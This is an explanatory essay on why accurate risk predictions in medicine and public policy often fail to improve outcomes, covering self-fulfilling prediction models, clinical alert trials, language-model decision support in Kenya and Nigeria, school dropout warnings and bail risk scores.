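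Doctors use forecasts of risk in two opposite ways. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high risk of a heart attack, but when treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may reserve it for those likely to do well. The right approach depends on who benefits from the treatment, which a forecast of risk doesn't measure.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with a poor forecast, who are those with fast-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it does nothing for slow-growing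 ones.

Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. With treatment, 80% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without treatment, survival stays at 80% for slow tumours but drops to 25% for fast ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.66 |
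| Slow tumours only | 80% | 25% | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| Fast tumours only | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0.66 |

The model leads the hospital to treat only slow tumours, which lowers average survival by 12.5 points. Treating only fast tumours would have spared just as many patients the side effects without causing any extra deaths.

The model also appears to improve. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast ones. When the hospital treats everyone, these shares are 80/130 and 50/70, or 62% and 71%. When it treats only slow tumours, they are 80/105 and 75/95, or 76% and 79%. The model ranks patients better because those with fast tumours, who were already predicted to do worse, now die more often.

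Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it worsens the expected outcome for some group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. The radiotherapy model is both. They also prove that if treatment helps every group, reserving it for patients with the best forecasts can never lower the AUC. This holds however accurate the model was at first, so good results on past records don't rule out harm.

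In a simulation of many combinations of survival rates and treatment effects, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even where the effects were moderate and similar in both groups. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, as it does in the example.

### Reading a change in accuracy

A rising AUC can also be good news. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out eight cases, which depend on whom doctors treat under the model, whom they treated before, and whether the AUC rises or falls:

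| Treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best forecasts | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best forecasts | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with the worst forecasts | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with the worst forecasts | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In each case treatment changes for only one group, and the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart. If treatment changed for the patients with worse forecasts, a rising AUC means they are now doing even worse, whereas if it changed for those with better forecasts, a rising AUC means they are now doing even better.

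The last row shows how a hospital could abandon a good model. Suppose it has never offered radiotherapy, so 80% of patients with slow tumours and 25% of those with fast tumours survive. It builds a model and begins giving radiotherapy to the patients with the worst forecasts. Survival among patients with fast tumours doubles to 50%, and average survival rises from 52.5% to 65%. But the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.66, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might conclude that the model had stopped working.

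A calibration check would reveal a change in both hospitals. In the first, the model predicts a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 25% survive. In the second, it predicts a 25% chance for these patients, but 50% survive. The model loses its calibration in both hospitals, even though using it caused deaths in the first and saved lives in the second.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this into a general result. For patients of type x, the change in the outcome rate after doctors start using the model is

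(change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on patients of type x)

If the model was calibrated on past records, its forecast equals the outcome rate from before doctors used it. If it is still calibrated after they start using it, its forecast also equals the new rate. The two rates must then be the same, so for each type of patient, either doctors give the same treatment as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for deciding on treatment.

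This conclusion goes slightly too far, because a decision can be valuable without changing the predicted outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so rain forecasts stay calibrated and still help people stay dry. In the radiotherapy example, if a hospital stopped treating slow tumours, survival would not change and its model would stay calibrated, but half of its patients would avoid pointless side effects. The conclusion does hold if the model's only purpose is to improve the outcome it predicts.

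### How far the result reaches

The table of eight cases relies on strong assumptions: the model divides patients into two types, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, they now follow the model exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues chose this simple setting to isolate the problem, and they don't recommend using the table to evaluate new models.

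The assumption about past treatment is especially important. Suppose doctors had been treating a random half of each group, and treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% for slow tumours and from 25% to 50% for fast ones. If the doctors start treating only slow tumours, average survival falls from 53.75% to 52.5%. But if treatment instead raises survival from 50% to 80% for slow tumours and from 40% to 50% for fast ones, the same change raises average survival from 55% to 60%. The AUC rises in both cases, so it no longer shows whether patients are better off on average.

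If a hospital starts using a better drug in the same month as the model, survival may improve because of the drug rather than the forecasts. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after the model was introduced is still more informative than comparing AUCs, but it can't separate the effects of the drug and the model.

Forecasts of risk can still guide treatment well if patients at higher risk also benefit more, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group. It then prevents five among 100 people with a 20% risk and one among 100 people with a 4% risk, so ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. The principal needs evidence that the drug reduces risk by about the same proportion in each group she is comparing, not a separate estimate of the effect on each patient.

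The radiotherapy example resembles real cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile. That assumption may be correct, but someone has to show that more treatment doesn't help these patients, and the score's accuracy is not evidence of that.

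### Forecasting benefit instead of risk

The direct solution is to forecast what would happen to a patient under each treatment. University Medical Center Utrecht's *Uses and pitfalls with AI for decision support* (2024), a set of teaching slides, distinguishes three quantities. Let X be what doctors know about a patient, T the treatment (1 if given, 0 if not) and Y the outcome. E stands for the average:

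- **Prediction:** E[Y | X]
- **Treatment effect:** E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]
- **Prediction under intervention:** E[Y | do(T = t), X]

An ordinary prediction averages over the treatments doctors gave in the past, whereas a prediction under intervention gives a separate chance of survival for each option. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, that chance would be 50% with radiotherapy and 25% without it. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would be 80% either way. The doctor and patient can then weigh any gain in survival against the side effects.

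These numbers are much harder to get. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital has treated everyone, so its records contain no untreated patients with fast tumours. No model can learn the 25% from those records. The hospital would have to find it in a trial or another hospital's data, or rely on knowledge of how tumours respond to radiation.

There was usually a reason why some patients were treated and others weren't. If doctors gave radiotherapy to the fittest patients, it will appear to work better than it does. If they gave it to the sickest, it may appear to do harm. Researchers can correct for this only if they have measured everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and they can't confirm from the data alone that they have.

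Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they are often too small to show who benefits most. Suppose a trial gives a treatment to 500 of its 1,000 patients and about half of all patients survive. The standard error of the estimated effect (the likely size of its error from chance) is about 3.2 percentage points. If the researchers split the patients into two equal groups and compare the effects in each, the standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points. They would need four times as many patients to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect. Trials may also lack information that a model needs, such as how fast each tumour was growing.

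Estimated effects are also harder to check than predictions. A hospital can test a survival model by waiting to see who survives, but it never sees how the same patient would have done under the other treatment. To check an estimated effect, researchers have to compare groups. For example, among trial patients for whom the model predicts a 20-point benefit, they can check whether survival was 20 points higher in those who received the treatment.

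University Medical Center Utrecht advises hospitals against building an ordinary risk model and then testing in a trial whether it helps, because patients in the trial could suffer or die from a policy that nobody had good reason to expect would work. It recommends predictions under intervention, even though estimating them from past records takes strong assumptions. Doctors can at least foresee how such a model will affect patients, and can check its advice against earlier trials before using it. The final test is still a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

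## What happened when clinicians were given accurate predictions?

Researchers have tested only a very small proportion of published prediction models for their effect on patients, as Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. In several large trials, giving clinicians fairly accurate predictions did not improve their patients' outcomes. Results look better where the prediction came with a specific action to take, but most of those studies are weaker.

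Many of these trials report results as ratios between the two groups, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A relative risk is a ratio of probabilities, while an odds ratio is a ratio of odds. An odds ratio of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a drop in risk from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 33% (odds of 1 to 2).

### Nausea after surgery

About four in ten patients at University Medical Center Utrecht felt sick or vomited in the day after an operation. Anaesthetists can give preventive drugs during surgery, but these have side effects, so guidelines recommend giving more of them to patients at higher risk. The hospital's model calculated the risk from seven facts:

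z = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 (if female) − 0.50 (if a smoker) + 0.60 (if prone to motion sickness or sick after past surgery) + 0.48 (if abdominal or middle-ear surgery) + 0.35 (if an inhaled anaesthetic) − 1.16 (if going home the same day)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness and is staying in hospital after abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic has a z of 1.23 and a risk of 77%. A 40-year-old man who smokes, never gets motion sickness and is going home the same day after minor surgery with an intravenous anaesthetic has a risk of 10%.

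When the researchers tested an earlier version of the model on their own patients, its AUC was only 0.62 and its predictions were too extreme. Refitting the model to local data made the predictions less extreme, though they were still slightly too low. It also raised the AUC to 0.68, which is closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1).

From March 2006 to December 2007, the team ran a trial with 79 anaesthetists and 12,032 patients. They randomised doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who saw predictions for half of her patients might learn from them and treat the other half differently too. Doctors in one group saw each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation. They also attended teaching sessions on the model and the drugs, but nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk. The analysis excluded doctors with fewer than 50 patients, leaving 57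 doctors and 11,613 patients.

| | Usual care | Risk on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk tenth: no preventive drug | 75% | 82% |
| Highest-risk tenth: no preventive drug | 23% | 12% |
| Highest-risk tenth: two or more drugs | 23% | 52% |
| All patients: nausea or vomiting within 24 hours | 43% | 41% |

The doctors used the predictions much as the researchers had hoped, but their patients were sick about as often as those in the comparison group (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.10). The raw gap of two points was probably partly luck, because patients in the group with predictions had slightly lower predicted risks to begin with (37% on average, against 39%).

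The researchers considered three explanations but couldn't tell which was right: the model wasn't accurate enough, the doctors didn't change their prescribing enough, or the drugs worked less well on ordinary patients than in earlier trials, which had often enrolled only high-risk groups. The change in prescribing was modest. A statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors estimated that they prescribed at 2.0 times the usual rate (1.6 to 2.4), but the raw average was about 0.75 drugs per patient, compared with the usual 0.66. The researchers had assumed that each drug would prevent a quarter of cases and had planned for a ten-point fall in the case rate. A rough calculation from the figures for each tenth of patients, using that assumption, gives an expected fall of only about two points.

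The change was small partly because doctors without the model were already giving more drugs to higher-risk patients. A prediction can improve a decision only to the extent that it adds to what the doctor already knows.

A follow-up study by Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, used the same model in the same hospital but added a treatment recommendation. It compared a period of usual care with a later period in which doctors had the tool, among 1,483 inpatients. Higher-risk patients received 0.5 more drugs each (0.4 to 0.6) in the later period. The odds ratio for nausea and vomiting was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 would reduce that to about 31%.

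This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the improvement. For example, 34 of the 42 senior doctors who treated patients in the follow-up had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which might have persuaded them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues reply that prescribing and nausea both changed most for the patients at highest risk, as they would if the tool were responsible. But doctors who had learned from the trial that high-risk patients were getting too few drugs might have produced the same pattern.

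The fall in sickness in the follow-up study may also have had causes other than the recommendation. In the randomised trial, the highest-risk tenth of patients received on average about half a drug more than under usual care, yet 68% of them were sick, compared with 69% under usual care. In the follow-up, a similar increase in drugs came with a large fall in sickness. This comparison is crude, and the highest-risk tenth is a small group. No single study at the hospital has randomised doctors between the two formats.

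Interviews with the doctors suggest why a recommendation might help. They said a bare percentage took effort to use, especially in a busy operating theatre and for a decision they usually made by intuition. They also had to weigh the risk against things the model left out, such as whether a drug might disturb the patient's heart rhythm. Someone has to decide how many side effects are acceptable to prevent a given amount of nausea, and in the follow-up the people who wrote the recommendation had done much of this in advance. Kappen and colleagues concluded that a hospital that wants almost no nausea must set lower thresholds and accept more drug use. Whether to do so is a value judgement that a better forecast could not settle.

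### Predictions that doctors did not act on

The Utrecht doctors changed what they did, but in SUPPORT, an earlier American project on seriously ill patients, predictions and considerable extra help made almost no difference to decisions. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results.

The project began by observing 4,301 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995) used data from all these patients to build a model that predicted survival over the next 180 days.

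The trial that followed included 4,804 patients, and the researchers randomised groups of doctors by specialty. Doctors in one group received the patient's chance of surviving to each day over the next six months, the likely results of resuscitation, and the chance of serious disability after two months. A trained nurse also talked to patients, families and staff, found out what each patient wanted, and encouraged doctors to plan for it. The results, as ratios between the groups, were:

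| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (number or timing) | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge of wishes not to be resuscitated | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

Doctors may have learned a little more about what patients wanted, but the trial did not detect that they acted on it. Patients' pain was, if anything, slightly worse. Only 40% of patients whose doctors received predictions discussed resuscitation with them, compared with 37% under usual care.

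In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), several of whom had worked on the trial, sorted critics' many explanations for the failure into 11 groups. Some critics thought that doctors could ignore the nurses too easily, that the approach was too polite, or that it presented the information badly. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the groups and judged each inadequate to explain the failure. The remaining suggestion was that improving decisions one patient at a time was the wrong aim. SUPPORT is therefore a reason not to treat the Utrecht follow-up as a general remedy, since SUPPORT's doctors had far more help than a number on a screen and the intervention still failed.

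*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) tested a prediction that came with much less additional support. The trial, REVEAL-HF, randomised 3,124 patients in a Connecticut hospital group. When clinicians opened the record of a patient in the alert group, they saw a model's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year. The model had an AUC of 0.74 in these patients.

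During the study, 38.9% of patients in the alert group died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% under usual care. A simple calculation from the patient numbers gives an interval for the difference from about 3.8 percentage points lower with alerts to 3.0 points higher. The alerts also did not significantly change clinicians' decisions about heart-failure drugs, implanted defibrillators or referral to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure.

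It is hard to tell whether clinicians ignored the predictions or had no useful way to act on them. The Hospitalist (2021), a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that a discussant said nearly 75% of the patients were at low risk and a risk score would change few of the available treatments. But palliative care was available, and the magazine reported that clinicians referred no more of the high-risk patients to it in the alert group (15.6%) than under usual care (23.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. The alert also showed a five-colour bar running from very low to very high risk, so the score was not hard to interpret.

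Ahmad acknowledged that many clinicians may have paid little attention to the alert. He also told Healio (2022), a medical news site, that risk scores should come with recommendations, because otherwise clinicians "do not know what to do with this information". The trial didn't test adding recommendations. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledged, in remarks quoted by AJMC, that the predictions may have helped a subset of patients too small for the trial to detect.

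### An alert that may have caused deaths

A trial by Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, casts doubt on the common assumption among hospitals that a new alert is harmless because clinicians can always dismiss it. Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in kidney function that doctors often miss. It usually shows up in a blood test before the patient feels anything. The alert reported an injury that had already happened, so it was not a forecast, but the trial tested the hope behind such forecasts, that doctors who know more will do better.

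The trial included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. In the alert group, a message popped up whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened a patient's record. It linked to a menu of low-risk tests but gave no advice about that patient.

Clinicians responded a little to the alerts. They ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% under usual care, and a urine test for 17.0% and 14.9%. But about the same share of patients died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury within 14 days, 21.3% in the alert group and 20.9% under usual care (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13).

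At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 under usual care (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31) after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. At the usual-care death rate, the alert group would have had about 27 fewer deaths. At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk of death was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

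This result is worth taking seriously, partly because the usual-care death rate at the non-teaching hospitals matched their rate from two years earlier, so the gap didn't come from unusually few deaths in the comparison group. Wilson and colleagues had also decided to compare hospitals before the alerts began at either non-teaching hospital. But a surprising result in one part of a trial is often a fluke, and they grouped hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals also had just 765 of the patients.

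The researchers looked for a cause but didn't find one. They thought extra fluids might have overloaded patients, but accounting for fluids didn't remove the effect. Neither did accounting for drugs, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. The alert might have distracted clinicians from more urgent problems, or made them feel they had to do something. Wilson and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis generating" and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status. Even so, they conclude that hospitals shouldn't introduce purely informational alerts for kidney injury, and should reconsider those they already use.

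### Sorting the failures

These trials went wrong at different points, and the remedy depends on where:

| | What clinicians did | How patients fared | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Almost the same as usual | No better | Prediction ignored |
| REVEAL-HF | The same as usual | No better | Prediction ignored, or no useful action available |
| Utrecht, risks only | Gave high-risk patients more drugs | No better | Action too small or ineffective |
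| Kidney alert | Ordered slightly more fluids and tests | No better overall, more deaths at two hospitals | Action too small or ineffective, with possible harm |

If clinicians ignore a prediction, a clearer message or a recommendation might help. If no treatment would change the outcome, neither a better message nor a better model will improve it, though patients may still want to know the risk so they can plan. If clinicians act and nothing improves, they may need a better treatment. Greater accuracy would directly address only one possible explanation for these four results, that the Utrecht model picked out the wrong patients.

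Predictions also have limited effect when clinicians rarely change treatment in response. The overall effect on patients is roughly the share whose treatment changes, multiplied by the effect of that change. In the kidney trial, the alert led to a fluid drip for about 4 more patients in 100. Even if the drip prevented a bad outcome for one in ten of them, the overall rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. The trial couldn't have detected a benefit that small, because its interval for the change in that rate ran from a 1.4-point fall to a 2.7-point rise.

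### Warnings and prompts that led to action

Some hospital software warns staff about signs that a patient is getting worse, such as falling blood pressure, early enough for them to respond, and it matters who gets the warning. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The alerts were highly specific, meaning patients who stayed well seldom triggered one. But when the software sent alerts to the nurse manager, patients were no less likely to die or need intensive care.

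In a British hospital, by contrast, the warnings went to a rapid response team, which goes to the bedside and starts treatment. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared 2,139 patients before the system began with 2,263 afterwards. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 (8.1% of patients) to 147 (6.5%). A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for this fall of almost zero to about three percentage points.

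A warning plausibly does more good when it reaches people who are ready to act. But Subbe and colleagues' study has the same weakness as the Utrecht follow-up, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The review also describes a before-and-after study of 6,289 patients in which deaths fell on a ward with older, sicker patients but not on a second ward with the same system.

Small studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how easily such comparisons can mislead. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports that the share of sepsis patients who died in one hospital fell from 37.9% in 2010 to 24.1% in 2015. Over the same years, the share who died within 28 days went from 16.8% to 18.8%, with no clear trend in between. Either measure alone could easily give readers the wrong impression of the warnings.

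The best evidence for prompting doctors comes from cancer care. Doctors are supposed to talk with seriously ill patients about what they understand and what matters to them, but most patients die without such a conversation. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a system for prompting these talks in nine clinics with 20,506 patients. Every clinic started with usual care, and groups of clinics then switched to the system in random order, four weeks apart. Because some clinics had switched while others hadn't, the researchers could separate the system's effect from changes that affected all the clinics at once.

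A model predicted each patient's risk of dying within six months and flagged anyone at 10% or more. By the end of the study, 35.2% of flagged patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Each week, doctors received an email that compared how often they and their colleagues held these conversations and listed flagged patients with upcoming appointments. They also got a text message on the morning of the appointment, unless they had opted out.

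Recorded conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of appointments with flagged patients (adjusted odds ratio 2.62, 1.84 to 3.72). Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospice use, intensive care near the end of life and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

The predictions may explain only part of the improvement. Conversations also became about three times as common at appointments with patients the model hadn't flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0%. The text messages didn't cover these patients, but the emails comparing doctors with their colleagues did, so some of the improvement probably came from peer pressure. The result on cancer drugs is less certain than its adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57) suggests, because the raw percentages imply about 0.70 and only 24 patients in the usual-care group had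 received late treatment. It also covers only patients who died. If a forecast led a doctor to withhold a drug that would have kept a patient alive, as in the theory of harmful self-fulfilling models, the case would count as a success on this measure.

Even with a more accurate model, doctors in a pilot study at an American hospital usually did not act on predictions they agreed with. The study, reported in *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024), used a model with an AUC of 0.90 to tell doctors which newly transferred patients were at risk of dying within 30 days. The doctors agreed that all 42 patients in the group were at risk, but planned a conversation about goals or a palliative consultation for only nine. In an earlier group of 42 patients, the figure was four. The paper reports this difference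 as highly significant, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size in such small groups.

### Language models in clinics

Besides giving a clinician a percentage, a language model can read the notes, point out a likely mistake and suggest what to do instead, which should address some of the problems with bare predictions. Clinicians do seem to respond to this kind of advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria to draft a care plan for each patient, get feedback from a language model, and revise the plan if they wished. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice, whereas the clinicians in REVEAL-HF barely changed anything. However, the changes in prescribing and the health workers' satisfaction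 don't show that patients benefited.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) examined the use of a tool called AI Consult in patient care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool runs inside the clinics' electronic records and alerts clinicians only when it detects a possible error in the notes or the treatment. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers came from Penda Health and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, and the reviewers judged the quality of care only from the records.

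*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool at 16 of the network's clinics. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

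The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Spending on antibiotics also fell. But the medical news site ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

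This result leaves open whether the tool helps or harms patients. If the groups were about equal in size, the interval for the difference in failure rates runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points lower with the tool to 0.8 points higher, and it would be wider after allowing for similarities among patients who saw the same clinician. The tool might therefore have reduced treatment failures by nearly a fifth or increased them by more than a third. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in a setting like this. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% requires about 146,000 patients, even if clinicians don't differ from one another.

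Better decisions can easily have such a small effect, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose 30% of visits involve a diagnostic error, and the tool prevents 16% of those errors. It prevents an error in about 5 of 100 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have made treatment fail, the failure rate drops by only about 0.1 percentage points. The tool could still be worth having if it is cheap and safe, but a clinic is unlikely to see the benefit in its own figures.

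High scores on simulated cases are even less direct evidence that a model helps patients. A written case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, whereas a clinician has to find them by questioning and examining the patient. A model can also get full marks for a diagnosis that the clinician would have made anyway, or that leads to no useful treatment. These scores can show that a model is worth testing in a clinic, but they don't measure whether it helps.

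Trials that count illness and death need many patients, so researchers may measure clinicians' decisions instead. These measures are quicker and cheaper to collect, but they may not reflect how patients fare unless strong evidence already links the decision to the outcome. In the Utrecht trial, doctors prescribed more of the recommended drugs to the right patients without reducing nausea. In the kidney trial, clinicians ordered more of the tests they were supposed to order, while more patients died at two of the hospitals.

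## What happened when forecasts guided public policy?

Public agencies use forecasts to decide which students need help, which defendants to release before trial and which families to visit. Many of these forecasts rank people fairly well, but field tests have seldom shown that using them improves outcomes. The best evidence of a benefit comes from a child-protection trial in which social workers consulted a risk score but did not simply follow it.

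### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

About 90% of Wisconsin's high-school students graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. In 2012 the state launched a Dropout Early Warning System for students in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14). It uses more than 40 facts about each student and school, such as test scores, family income and school size, to predict whether the student will graduate on time. It labels about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk, and the state recommends that schools help the high-risk group first.

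Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. On-time graduation was nearly 97% in the low-risk group, 83% in the moderate group and under 70% in the high-risk group, and the AUC was 0.80. The scores understated students' chances of graduating, and the error was larger for White students, which distorted the ranking. In groups where 80% of students graduated, White students had a predicted chance of about 35% and other students about 60%. A school working down the list from the highest predicted risk would therefore reach White students before other students who were equally likely to drop out.

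The researchers tested whether the labels helped by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These students are nearly alike except for their label, so the label probably explains any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimated gain from being labelled moderate instead of low was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of five points would be valuable, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The method provides little information about students far from the cutoffs, so it could have missed a benefit for those at the highest risk.

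Lack of use doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the comparison covered only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. Schools in those districts may still have had nothing useful to offer the students they identified. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

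### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each student, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students that the first model ranked as riskiest, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of the riskiest 11% in the second model's ranking.

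The first model is better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that it would not produce more graduates. Suppose a tutoring programme raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Giving it to 1,000 students from either group would add 50 graduates.

This conclusion depends on the programme helping both groups equally. If it prevented one in eight dropouts, it would add about 49 graduates in the first group and 40 in the second, so the individual predictions would be worth having. But students in the second group had better attendance and test scores, so they might be easier to help. We can't tell from either model's accuracy which is true.

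Ranking schools also lets a state use remedies that it can't give to one student at a time, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a technology news site, that predictions for whole schools or districts are "much more actionable". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. But struggling students in good schools would come last. About 10% of the students tested had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not flag them.

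Forecasts may help more when they come with a service. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The result doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because the programme combined data with advising.

### What better bail decisions could achieve

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The main risks of release are that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The decision seems well suited to prediction, but the records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

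*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and several co-authors found a partial way around this. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the defendants released by lenient judges gave some indication of how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. In simulations, releasing defendants according to a model's predictions could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

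The gains were so large because the judges were inconsistent. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. But these figures are estimates of what would happen if the model made the decisions, whereas in practice judges receive a score and decide for themselves.

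### What judges did with risk scores

Researchers ran a randomised trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and it adds a warning flag for violence. A second formula turns these into a recommendation. Clerks gave the judge the scores and recommendation if the case number was even, and withheld them if it was odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

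In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 75% of defendants without cash bail when the tool was absent and 74% when it was present. The tool made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and 76% when the judge did.

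The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to release someone who then offended or missed court, or to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Always following the tool's recommendations would have been worse, because too many of them were for cash bail.

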